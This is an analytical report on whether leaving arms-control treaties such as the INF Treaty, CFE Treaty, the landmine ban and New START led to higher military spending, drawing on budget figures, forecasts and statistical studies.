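The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. It had clearly prepared for the exit, although buying missiles in quantity took longer. The treaty had banned this whole class of missile, so there is no earlier purchasing budget for comparison, and any spending on these weapons counts as an increase.

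The Army now has three systems that can reach the ranges the INF Treaty banned. Typhon is a truck-drawn launcher for the Tomahawk and the SM-6, both missiles the Navy already used. The Precision Strike Missile is a ballistic missile that replaces an older, shorter-ranged one. Dark Eagle is a hypersonic glider on a ground-launched rocket.

The end of the INF Treaty affected each programme differently. The treaty would have banned Typhon, which was fairly easy to build because its missiles already existed. The Precision Strike Missile would have entered service anyway, because the Army had designed it for a range of 499 kilometres, just inside the treaty's limit. The Army extended that range after the United States withdrew. Dark Eagle shares its glider and rocket with a Navy weapon that the treaty would have allowed, so some of the development money would have been spent regardless.

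The Army requested 1,134 Precision Strike Missiles for fiscal 2027 at about $1.9 billion, or roughly $1.7 million each (DefenseScoop, 2026). The request for Dark Eagle, by contrast, was $749 million, down from $983 million the year before (Liang, 2026). Together the two requests come to about $2.6 billion, or 0.3 per cent of US military spending in 2025.

Larger purchases may follow. Liang reports that the Pentagon plans to buy thousands of ground-launched, intermediate-range hypersonic missiles over five years. The Navy plans to buy 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles by fiscal 2031 for $10.1 billion. If Congress funds these plans, the biggest American purchases of missiles in this class will come seven to twelve years after the United States left the INF Treaty.

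These sums are far smaller than the rise in the Army's request for missiles in general. The Army asked for $36.6 billion for missiles in fiscal 2027, up from about $6.5 billion the year before, and the Precision Strike Missile accounts for only 5 per cent of that request. Defense Daily's *Army Seeks Massive $36.6 Billion Missiles Investment In FY '27* reports large increases for Patriot and THAAD interceptors. The INF Treaty never limited these interceptors, which shoot down other missiles. The Army wanted to rebuild its stocks, and American forces had just fired Precision Strike Missiles in a campaign against Iran. About two-thirds of the money depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill, so the request is not yet evidence of spending.

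### Oreshnik and the end of Russia's moratorium

After the INF Treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. It withdrew the promise in August 2025 and blamed American deployments. The United States had sent a Typhon missile battery to the Philippines in April 2024 and had announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany.

The order of events makes this a less convincing example of action and reaction than it first appears, because Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, nine months before it gave up the moratorium. Putin then promised to station Oreshnik in Belarus, and Belarus announced the missile's arrival in December 2025.

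Oreshnik's origins are better evidence that the exit mattered. American officials said that it derived from the RS-26 Rubezh, one of the projects that Russia left out of its armament programme at the end of 2017, when money was short and the INF Treaty still applied. Russia revived the missile after the treaty ended, but also during a war in which it was using conventional missiles in large numbers and wanted to deter Western governments from helping Ukraine. The war is probably the more important cause. Russia had already deployed the 9M729, so the treaty might not have stopped it from reviving the missile.

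### China and the American allies

The INF Treaty never restricted China, so China's missile build-up is evidence against attributing the spread of these weapons to the American exit. Leaving the treaty did allow the United States to respond with land-based missiles, and the Army's first overseas deployment of Typhon was to a country close to China rather than to Europe.

China's missiles therefore gave the United States a reason both to leave the INF Treaty and to buy missiles of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) mentions both Chinese and Russian weapons in explaining why the Army wants longer-range missiles. If the treaty had survived, the United States would probably have bought more missiles for ships and aircraft instead, which might have cost more because a truck is much cheaper than a ship.

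Other countries have been acquiring long-range missiles too. In January 2024 Japan agreed to buy up to 400 Tomahawks for its ships, and that July France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed to develop ground-launched missiles together. None of the five belonged to the INF Treaty, so its end did not release them from a legal obligation. They had been content to do without such weapons for decades, and sought them because the threat from China, North Korea or Russia had grown. Burrows also cites Israel's and Iran's use of long-range missiles in their 2025 war as a sign of wider interest in them.

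The rivalries may now be connected. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, told Burrows that the United States could add weapons to counter China and that Russia could then enlarge its nuclear arsenal in response. This would be the three-sided instability that Smith described in Richardson's model, but so far it is a forecast.

### Three forecasts from October 2018

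After Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control specialist quoted in The National Interest, doubted that the United States would "deploy much that would have been prohibited by the treaty", but expected Russia to go "gangbusters". He looked right about the United States for several years, until the Army began ordering Precision Strike Missiles by the hundred and sent Typhon launchers abroad. He was closer on Russia, which introduced the Oreshnik missile, though the war in Ukraine would have led it to build many more missiles with or without the treaty.

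The National Interest predicted that the exit would lead to billions of dollars in spending on new missiles, and the Precision Strike Missile alone now costs billions over two years. It was too pessimistic about finding countries to host them, since the Philippines, which it named as a doubtful candidate, was the first to accept Typhon. It also expected defence budgets to shrink, so that new missiles would crowd out more important projects. The Pentagon's 2027 request did propose reducing or ending funding for a radar aircraft and two helicopters (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it also sought more money for missiles, ships and missile defence.

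Arbatov made the most detailed forecast, but was wrong about where American missiles would go. He expected them in Eastern Europe and specifically not in Western Europe. The plan announced in 2024 was to deploy them in Germany, and in August 2025 Burrows still described the European deployment as planned. Arbatov also expected Russian defence cuts, but Russia went on to fight the largest European war since 1945. He was right that NATO would spend more and that the competition would draw in other countries. He expected the treaty's collapse to cause the increase in NATO spending, but the largest increases came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

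## What happened in Europe when limits on conventional forces and mines were abandoned?

NATO's European members cut their military spending for years after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007, and their budgets began to recover only after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. By contrast, some of the five states that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 had plans within months to make or buy mines. The responses probably differed because the CFE ceilings were far above what European governments wanted to own, whereas the landmine ban allowed no mines, and because those governments feared Russia much less in 2007 than in 2025.

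### The CFE Treaty and its decay

The CFE Treaty gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings on the weapons most useful for a surprise attack. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Members eliminated more than 69,000 weapons by 1995. They also had to accept a yearly quota of inspections at barracks, air bases and storage sites. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports more than 4,000 of these inspections.

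The treaty restricted Russia most through its "flank" limits, which capped the equipment Russia could keep in its northern and southern border regions. These limits became a problem for Russia when it faced uprisings in the Caucasus in the mid-1990s, and the treaty's members loosened them in 1996. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia exceeded even the looser limits but stayed within its overall ceilings.

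Because NATO was admitting former members of the Warsaw Pact, the parties signed an adapted treaty in 1999 with a separate ceiling for each country. Russia had the largest tank allowance, at 6,350, compared with 3,444 for Germany. But the adapted treaty never entered into force, mainly because of disputes over the Russian troops who remained in Georgia and Moldova against those governments' wishes.

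Russia gave six reasons for suspending the original treaty in 2007, according to Lippert, including NATO's expansion and the absence of CFE limits on the Baltic states, which had joined NATO. When Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, NATO's members suspended the treaty too and accused Russia of "disregard for arms control", the Kyiv Post reported. By then Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for 20 months and European military budgets were already rising, so it is impossible to isolate the withdrawal's effect on spending. The 2007 suspension is a better test, because more than six years passed before Russia seized Crimea.

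### European budgets after the suspension

Two sets of inflation-adjusted figures cover those years. NATO (2016) gives totals for its European members from 2008. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2014* (2016) starts earlier and covers every EU state except Denmark.

| Year | NATO's European members (billion dollars, 2010 prices) | EU states except Denmark (billion euros, 2010 prices) |
|---|---|---|
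| 2006 | – | 209 |
| 2007 | – | 206 |
| 2008 | 288 | 203 |
| 2009 | 279 | 201 |
| 2010 | 275 | 196 |
| 2011 | 266 | 191 |
| 2012 | 261 | 185 |
| 2013 | 257 | 182 |
| 2014 | 254 | 184 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 253 | 183 |

NATO's European members spent 12 per cent less on defence in 2014 than in 2008. Total EU spending had already fallen slightly in 2007, before the suspension took effect. In a later series from NATO (2017), which also includes Canada, spending fell every year from 2009 to 2014, then rose by 0.5 per cent in 2015 and 3.8 per cent in 2016.

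The small increase in the EU total in 2014 was not a build-up. Governments spent 11.7 per cent more on operations and maintenance that year, before adjustment for inflation, but 15 per cent less on buying equipment. If the decay of the CFE Treaty had started an arms race, spending on equipment should have risen.

Spending did not surge partly because European forces were already far below the ceilings and governments kept cutting. Between 2006 and 2014 the armed forces of the EU states shrank by 411,000 people, or 22 per cent. Governments that were disbanding units had little use for the right to own more tanks. NATO's members also stayed in the treaty until 2023, so the suspension did not free them to exceed its limits. It could have raised their spending only by making them more afraid of Russia.

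The European Defence Agency links the decline to the financial crisis that began in 2008, but its figures suggest that the crisis was only part of the explanation. From 2007 to 2013, total government spending in these countries rose by about 8 per cent in real terms while defence spending fell by nearly 12 per cent, reducing defence's share of government spending from 3.7 to 3.0 per cent. Some of the other spending, such as unemployment benefits, was hard to avoid in a recession, but governments that felt newly threatened would presumably have cut defence less.

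These years also count against the idea that losing inspections makes states plan for the worst and spend more. NATO lost its right to inspect Russian forces under the treaty in 2007, and its European members' spending fell for the next seven years. But they still had other sources of information, including observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty and the reports that European states make on their forces and exercises under the politically binding Vienna Document. So the case does not show what would happen if all such information disappeared at once.

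### Why Russia spent more

SIPRI estimates that Russia's military spending roughly doubled in real terms between 2005 and 2014. Taken alone, that increase might look like the surge that critics of treaty exits expect.

The timing of Russia's spending increases does not fit the suspension very well. Spending had been growing since the late 1990s, and one of the sharpest increases, of about 16 per cent, came in 2012, more than four years after the suspension. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia reduced its land forces to improve the quality and readiness of the units it kept, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. If the CFE ceilings had been the obstacle to a larger army, Russia should have added tanks and artillery west of the Urals.

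The military reform explains the pattern better. Smaller, readier forces need better pay and newer equipment, and from 2011 Russia had a ten-year armament programme worth about 20 trillion roubles. Oil income made this affordable, since oil sold for around $100 a barrel or more for most of 2011 to 2014. But oil cannot be the only cause, because military spending kept rising in 2009, when oil prices had collapsed. It also grew faster than the economy, from about 3 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 4 per cent in 2014.

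Lippert gives the treaty more weight. He sees higher spending and reform as other ways for Russia to correct a military balance it had failed to correct through arms control. On this view, a working adapted treaty might have reduced Russia's wish to spend. That is possible, but Russia suspended the original treaty less than a decade after the adapted one was signed, and its spending rose for most of that time, while Moscow still hoped for ratification.

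The suspension clearly changed where Russia could put its forces and how much others knew about them, and neither change required a bigger budget. The flank limits no longer restricted deployments near the Caucasus. Russia used a large exercise called Kavkaz to position troops for the attack on Georgia, and snap exercises to mobilise for the annexation of Crimea. Russia also lost less information than Western countries did, because it could still learn about their forces from its allies' inspections.

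### The loss of Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty did not limit weapons, so the American exit in 2020 and the Russian exit in 2021 had no direct effect on budgets, apart from saving the small cost of observation flights.

The treaty had also become less useful by then. It worked fairly well until 2014, but Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres and barred Ukrainian aircraft from flying over Russia. Ukrainian observers travelled in Canadian planes instead. European states with few satellites of their own probably lost the most when the flights over Russia stopped. Some may have paid for other sources of information, but the war that began two months after Russia left gave them a far stronger reason to do so.

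### Mines and cluster munitions since 2024

The most recent exits concern weapons that the departing states had given up completely. Lithuania left the cluster-munition ban in March 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban the following winter. On 7 March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country was considering leaving the cluster-munition ban too (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*).

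Finland has published the most detailed plan. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that the army wants two types, one triggered by a tripwire and the other by pressure. Each mine would cost about €100. Finland joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines to comply, so the order would roughly restore its former stockpile.

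Before Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention, its defence ministry said it would open talks on buying or making mines after the exit, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*. In December 2025, Brussels Signal (2025) reported that production would begin early the next year in cooperation with Finland. Poland had dismantled its own stockpile by 2016. It and Finland now plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). On 1 December 2026, the Finnish explosives company Forcit and two Polish firms signed a memorandum on making a family of mines in Poland. The investment still depends on first orders and financing (Teige, 2026, *Forcit Eyes Mine Production in Poland*).

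These plans came soon after the exits, but the spending is following more slowly. In July 2025 officials told Reuters that Finland and Lithuania would start production in 2026, according to Lehto. By October 2026 Finland had signed no contracts. It hoped to sign them by the end of 2027, begin production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s.

The sums are also small. Even if Finland spent its entire €100 million in one year, that would equal 0.05 per cent of EU states' defence spending in 2015.

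The governments give Russia as the reason for both the exits and the purchases. When the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine ban in March 2025, they said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). The history partly supports this. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research institute, notes that Russia's western neighbours joined the ban although Russia stayed outside it, and that they began to reconsider only after the invasion of 2022. By then they considered Russia more dangerous, though its legal position was the same.

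The ban still limited what these states could buy. If Finland had stayed in the treaty, it could have spent more on anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but not on a million anti-personnel mines. It would have had little reason to leave or to buy mines without the threat from Russia. So the threat probably led Finland to spend more on defending its border, and leaving the treaty added one weapon it could buy. The threat did not make leaving automatic, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

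These purchases are also unlikely to provoke Russia into a matching build-up. A minefield mainly slows an invader, so it threatens Russia's territory less than tanks or long-range missiles would, and Russia was already free to make mines. The main objection to the exits is humanitarian. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that they needlessly endanger civilians. Finland answers that it will keep its mines in warehouses in peacetime.

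### Did failed arms control help cause the war?

Lippert argues that the failure of conventional arms control was the most important cause of the war in Ukraine. If that is right, and the war made European states leave treaties and spend more, then the decay of the CFE Treaty did raise European spending, but indirectly, through the war, and about fifteen years later.

Lippert combines two methods. The first, process tracing, tests possible causes against the evidence from a sequence of events. Passing a weaker test shows only that a cause remains possible, while "smoking gun" evidence is hard to explain any other way. He lists 13 motives that scholars or Putin himself have given for the invasion, such as changing the government in Kyiv, stopping NATO's expansion and winning support at home. Most pass the weaker tests.

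He sees decisive evidence in two draft agreements that Russia sent to NATO and the United States on 17 December 2021. The draft for NATO would have barred NATO's older members from stationing forces in countries where they had none on 27 May 1997. The draft for the United States would have kept American bombers, warships and ground-launched missiles out of range of Russia. Neither contained demands about Russian speakers in Ukraine or the disputed territories in the east. The United States and NATO rejected the main points in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

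The second method is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Lippert thinks Russia would not have invaded if it had obtained a broad treaty that fixed an acceptable balance of forces. He also thinks Russia would still have invaded if the other disputes had been settled but the balance had kept shifting towards NATO. If Putin had mainly wanted eastern Ukraine, for example, he could have annexed the areas Russia already controlled without attacking Kyiv.

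Lippert acknowledges some of the study's weaknesses: he relies on public documents, without access to Russian archives or private discussions, and none of the evidence eliminates the rival explanations. He also mentions the suspicion that Moscow wrote the drafts expecting a refusal, to justify an attack it had already planned. Russia had massed close to 100,000 troops by then. If the suspicion is right, the drafts he treats as a smoking gun show what Russia wanted to be seen asking for, which may not be what it wanted.

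The counterfactual has a further problem. A treaty that met all of Moscow's demands would have given Russia much of what it might have hoped to gain by force, including an end to NATO's military activity in Ukraine, so Russia would unsurprisingly have had less reason to fight. The argument would be stronger if Lippert could show that a treaty NATO might realistically have signed would have been enough, but he concedes that nobody knows what balance Russia would have accepted.

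The same Russian ambitions may have both wrecked the treaties and led to the war. Russia kept troops in Georgia and Moldova, which blocked the adapted treaty, and then suspended its participation in the original. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes Russia as a state that wants to revise the European order, does not really fear a Western invasion and benefits from being unpredictable. In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (with Perkovich and van Hooft), Nadezhda Arbatova is more sympathetic to Russian complaints about NATO but also concludes that the war's origins are "not directly related" to the collapse of arms control. She traces them to disagreements about Europe's security order, rivalry over the former Soviet states and the uneven break-up of the Soviet Union.

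Lippert cites a report that Putin rejected a Ukrainian offer of neutrality soon after the invasion, and infers that keeping Ukraine out of NATO was not his main aim. But a leader who wanted to control Ukraine would also have had little use for neutrality, so the refusal fits a war of conquest at least as well as a war over the balance of forces. The evidence as a whole makes failed arms control a plausible contributing cause of the war, but not the main one.

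Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, makes a wider comparison, though it also has limits. He examined 22 agreements made since the First World War, scored each from 0 to 1 by how long it lasted and whether its members went to war, and looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. Thirteen were full successes and four were complete failures. The CFE Treaty scored 0.4. Like the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 and the INF Treaty, it limited the national forces of rival great powers without giving an outside body much authority over the agreement. Treaties of that kind usually failed.

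The scores depend partly on Lippert's judgement, and 22 cases are few for testing four conditions. Agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had identical conditions, yet he counts the first two as successes and the third as a failure. The study does not measure spending, but its result suggests that the treaties most likely to collapse are those between serious rivals, who have other reasons to arm.

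In the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *European Conventional Arms Control*, Lippert predicts that the present European build-up will lead to further arming, because Russia would eventually match a broad rearmament. He expects this to leave Europe poorer and no safer, and he recommends new limits instead. By contrast, the European Council on Foreign Relations argued before the invasion that Russia would negotiate seriously only after Europe had rearmed enough to remove Russia's military advantage.

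## What has followed the end of New START in 2026?

There is no public evidence that the United States or Russia added warheads to its missiles in the ten months after New START expired on 5 February 2026. American nuclear budgets are rising steeply, but mostly to pay for submarines, bombers and warheads that the government planned while the treaty was in force. Officials have begun to discuss buying more than planned, and China's growing arsenal is a large part of the argument for doing so.

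### From suspension to expiry

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. By late March Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Washington then withheld its own data.

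In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so it could have added 131 warheads without exceeding the treaty's limit. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one year after it expired, without inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

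Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect its limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The US government made no such promise in public. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use "if directed by the president".

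### Warheads in storage

The United States and Russia could both deploy many more warheads without building any. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that the American military has about 3,700 warheads, of which 1,770 are deployed. The deployed total is above New START's limit because it includes 100 short-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover, and about 300 weapons stored at bomber bases, most of which it did not count.

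The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add.

| Weapon | United States | Russia | How fast the United States could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Slower than for submarines; refilling 50 empty silos would take several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Many months, because each submarine has to return to port |
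| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

Loading the bombers would be the quickest way to deploy more warheads, but New START never prevented this because it counted each bomber as one warhead, even when fully loaded. The treaty's end therefore matters more for missiles.

Uploading is cheap. Roughly doubling the number of deployed American warheads would cost an estimated $100 million or so. The $62 million that Congress set aside for submarines would go towards reopening four missile tubes on each of 14 boats. That would make room for 56 more missiles, or 224 to 280 warheads at the present average of four or five per missile. The $62 million is less than 1 per cent of the $8.5 billion that the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 for one new Columbia-class submarine with its missiles.

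The $100 million estimate may be too low for land-based missiles. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the cost and time needed to load multiple warheads are unclear, and that at least some missiles would need a different payload bus, the part that carries and releases the warheads.

Uploading has military drawbacks too. A missile with more warheads has a shorter range, so submarines might have to patrol closer to their targets. Commanders would have fewer missiles suited to firing only one or two warheads. A missile in a silo also becomes a more tempting target when it carries three warheads, because an enemy could destroy all three at once. These drawbacks may restrain the Pentagon more than the price does.

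A build-up could therefore begin with little new money. Since February 2026, however, the American nuclear budget has grown without any known increase in deployed warheads.

### Ten months without limits

After New START expired, Admiral Rich Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said that putting several warheads on land-based missiles would be the president's decision. He added that "nothing's changed since" the expiry, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*.

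The submarine tubes also still seem to be closed. Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026) reported that in March Correll described the fleet as 14 boats with 20 tubes each, and *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) gave the same number per boat in October. These counts don't show that the Navy has decided against reopening the tubes, since the money was for work after 1 March 2026 and the Federation of American Scientists expected the job to take several months, if not years, and to meet strong internal opposition.

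American policy documents from the months before New START expired were fairly cautious. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States would "develop additional options" for its nuclear forces. The Pentagon's strategy, published in January, repeated the rest of his statement almost word for word but left out that phrase. Congress's defence policy act for fiscal 2026 was also less strident about preparing for an arms race than the previous year's, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

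There is less evidence about Russia, which keeps most of its defence budget secret. Its diplomats have complained about what the United States might do. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on Washington's declared readiness to use its spare capacity (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from Russian state media). If Moscow had detected an actual American upload, he would have had good reason to mention it. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the first six months without the treaty, reported that Washington had refused to hold talks in the current conditions.

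The lack of evidence would be more reassuring if inspections and data exchanges had continued. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot easily detect how many warheads a missile carries. Either side could have added a few warheads to its missiles unnoticed. A large increase would be harder to hide, especially if many submarines had to return to port for loading.

### Which money is new?

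The United States sought much more nuclear spending in its first budget request after New START expired. The Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in fiscal 2027, 15 per cent more than it requested a year earlier (Liang 2026, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). The Energy Department's nuclear agency requested another $27.4 billion for weapons work, up from the $24.2 billion Congress appropriated for 2026 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

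Costs had been rising for years before that, though. Every two years the Congressional Budget Office estimates what American nuclear forces will cost over the next decade. The table draws on its reports, including those for 2017, 2019 and 2023, and on *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* (Reif and Bugos, 2021). The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate made in | Period covered | Projected cost |
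|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

The projected cost more than doubled in eight years, all before New START expired. Part of the increase arises because each new estimate drops two early years and adds two later, more expensive ones. But programmes also became more expensive. Between the last two estimates, planned budgets for the eight years that both cover rose by $93 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2025). The main causes were the new Sentinel land-based missile, command and warning systems, and warhead factories.

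The planned number of weapons has hardly changed. In 2020 the United States intended to buy 12 Columbia submarines and 100 B-21 bombers and to deploy 400 new land-based missiles, a force designed to fit within New START's limits. In spring 2026 official plans still called for at least 12 submarines and 100 bombers. Most of the extra money is therefore paying for roughly the same force. Some of the modernisation dates back to promises Barack Obama made to senators in 2010.

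The Columbia programme accounts for about half of the latest rise in the Pentagon's nuclear request. The previous year's request included $11.2 billion for it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (2025). The new request includes $16.1 billion and fully funds the fourth boat. By contrast, requested spending on developing and buying Sentinel is slightly below what Congress approved for 2026.

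Even so, the government now wants to spend more than it planned two years ago. The Pentagon and Energy Department requests for 2027 add up to $98.8 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, using plans from March 2024, had expected annual budgets to peak at $91 billion in 2031. The two totals may not cover the same programmes, but cost overruns probably explain part of the gap. For example, the Navy's estimate for building all 12 Columbias rose from $126.4 billion to $146.4 billion in two years.

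So far, only small sums appear to be for new projects. The $62 million for submarine tubes is the clearest example of money for something New START prevented. The Energy Department also wants $100 million for a "futures" programme that appears to include three new weapon designs, but the treaty did not stop either side from designing weapons.

Larger purchases may follow. In April Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the Navy might buy three more Columbia-class submarines. At the 2020 price, those boats and their missiles would cost about $25.5 billion. The submarines would carry 48 missiles, raising the planned total of launchers and bombers from 783 to 831, above New START's limit of 800. If the treaty had survived, the United States would have had to cut other launchers or bombers to keep them. But most of that spending would be many years off.

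The United States also has reasons besides the end of the treaty to want more submarines. Correll pointed out that the present fleet has 280 tubes, whereas 12 Columbias will have 192. The Air Force might also add warheads to its old Minuteman missiles to cover delays in replacing them with Sentinel, an option it included in a 2020 plan, according to The Washington Times (2025). Adding warheads for that reason would not be a response to Russia, although Russia might still react to it.

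### China's build-up

China's arsenal, which New START did not cover, grew quickly while the treaty was in force. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, so the treaty's expiry cannot have caused that growth. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but American planners now have to think about deterring two large nuclear rivals at once.

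This concern was already pushing American policy towards a larger arsenal before 2026. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended a range of options for expansion. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, an adviser to President Joe Biden, said that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years unless its adversaries changed course. According to *Life after New START* (russianforces, 2026), American experts and politicians had essentially agreed on expansion by the time the treaty expired. It lists China's build-up first among their arguments and describes uploading as a largely symbolic step aimed at China.

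China is therefore a plausible common cause of both the treaty's end and any American build-up that follows. The treaty still mattered, because while it lasted the United States could respond to China only within the limits it had agreed with Russia. The United States can now exceed those limits, but Lavrov's promise of restraint depends on how many weapons it deploys, whatever country they are meant to deter. An American upload of warheads directed at China could end Russia's restraint.

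### Forecasts of a race

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate two days before the treaty expired that a temporary deal with Russia would still be useful. She warned against having to deal with China's build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. She was concerned that Russia could move faster if the United States started adding warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add 600 to 700 warheads to its missiles, compared with 800 to 900 in practice for the United States. Her argument therefore depends on Russia's speed rather than its capacity, and nobody can test it unless one side starts adding warheads.

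Other supporters of arms control also expected more competition. Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association, argued that both countries' modernisation programmes gave them the option to build up. The Federation of American Scientists thought a maximum upload of warheads was highly unlikely, but that immediate uploads on some weapons were possible, followed by gradual increases over a few years. Public evidence shows no immediate uploads so far, and it is too early to judge the rest of the forecast.

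Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy, who can point to the CSIS figures on missile growth, would say that little has happened because the treaty's expiry gave Russia no reason to change its plans. But little could also have happened because each side is holding back as long as the other does. It would help to distinguish these explanations if the United States put more warheads on its existing missiles, especially if Russia then exceeded the old limits without having prepared to do so beforehand.

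Some advocates of a larger arsenal want a fairly limited increase. Howard, a US Navy officer, argues for more missile tubes because the planned submarines would leave too few to deter both Russia and China for the next 50 years. That argument doesn't require the United States to match every Russian or Chinese warhead, although this might not reassure a rival.

The russianforces newsletter questioned whether Russia needed more warheads, and correctly predicted that Russia would keep Putin's offer open after the treaty expired. It also predicted that the United States would eventually add warheads to its missiles. It said Washington might instead stay within the limits without announcing it, but that this was not particularly likely. So far, unannounced US restraint best matches the public evidence. The newsletter suggested that opponents of Putin's offer feared this outcome because people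 might get used to the idea that numbers could stay under control without a treaty.

### The Shenzhen statement

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits on any country's arsenal and no timetable for talks.

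The three leaders also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but this is weak evidence of restraint. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed that statement in 1985, and five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

The promise of a dialogue is more significant, because earlier talks had stopped. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and its last formal meeting with China on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In February 2026 China still refused to join disarmament negotiations and insisted that the two larger powers make cuts first. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat that demand.

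China may not have dropped it in private. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building but had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. Trump called giving up that many, more than half of the American stockpile, "a hard thing" to do. The declaration also does not mention Putin's offer to observe New START's limits for just one year, to February 2027.

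## What do statistical studies say about treaties and military spending?

Statistical studies link military spending to wars and enemies much more clearly than to arms-control treaties. After governments signed treaties, their spending tended to stay down for about three years and then rise again. A search found no research on how leaving a treaty affects military budgets, though some work covers other effects of leaving.

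### Two centuries of agreements

*Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1994) comes closest to answering this question, using data from 1816 to 1992 to examine what happened before and after agreements. Governments tended to agree on arms limits when a military build-up was already slowing. The agreements did not lower spending beyond the short run, but international conflicts became significantly less frequent after them.

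Koubi's doctoral thesis, *Arms control agreements*, covers 1816 to 1987 and separates two kinds of treaty. "Peace" treaties control the number or quality of weapons, while "war" treaties set humanitarian rules for fighting. Military spending fell shortly before peace treaties and rose shortly before war treaties. Spending stayed restrained for about three years after both kinds, and then build-ups resumed.

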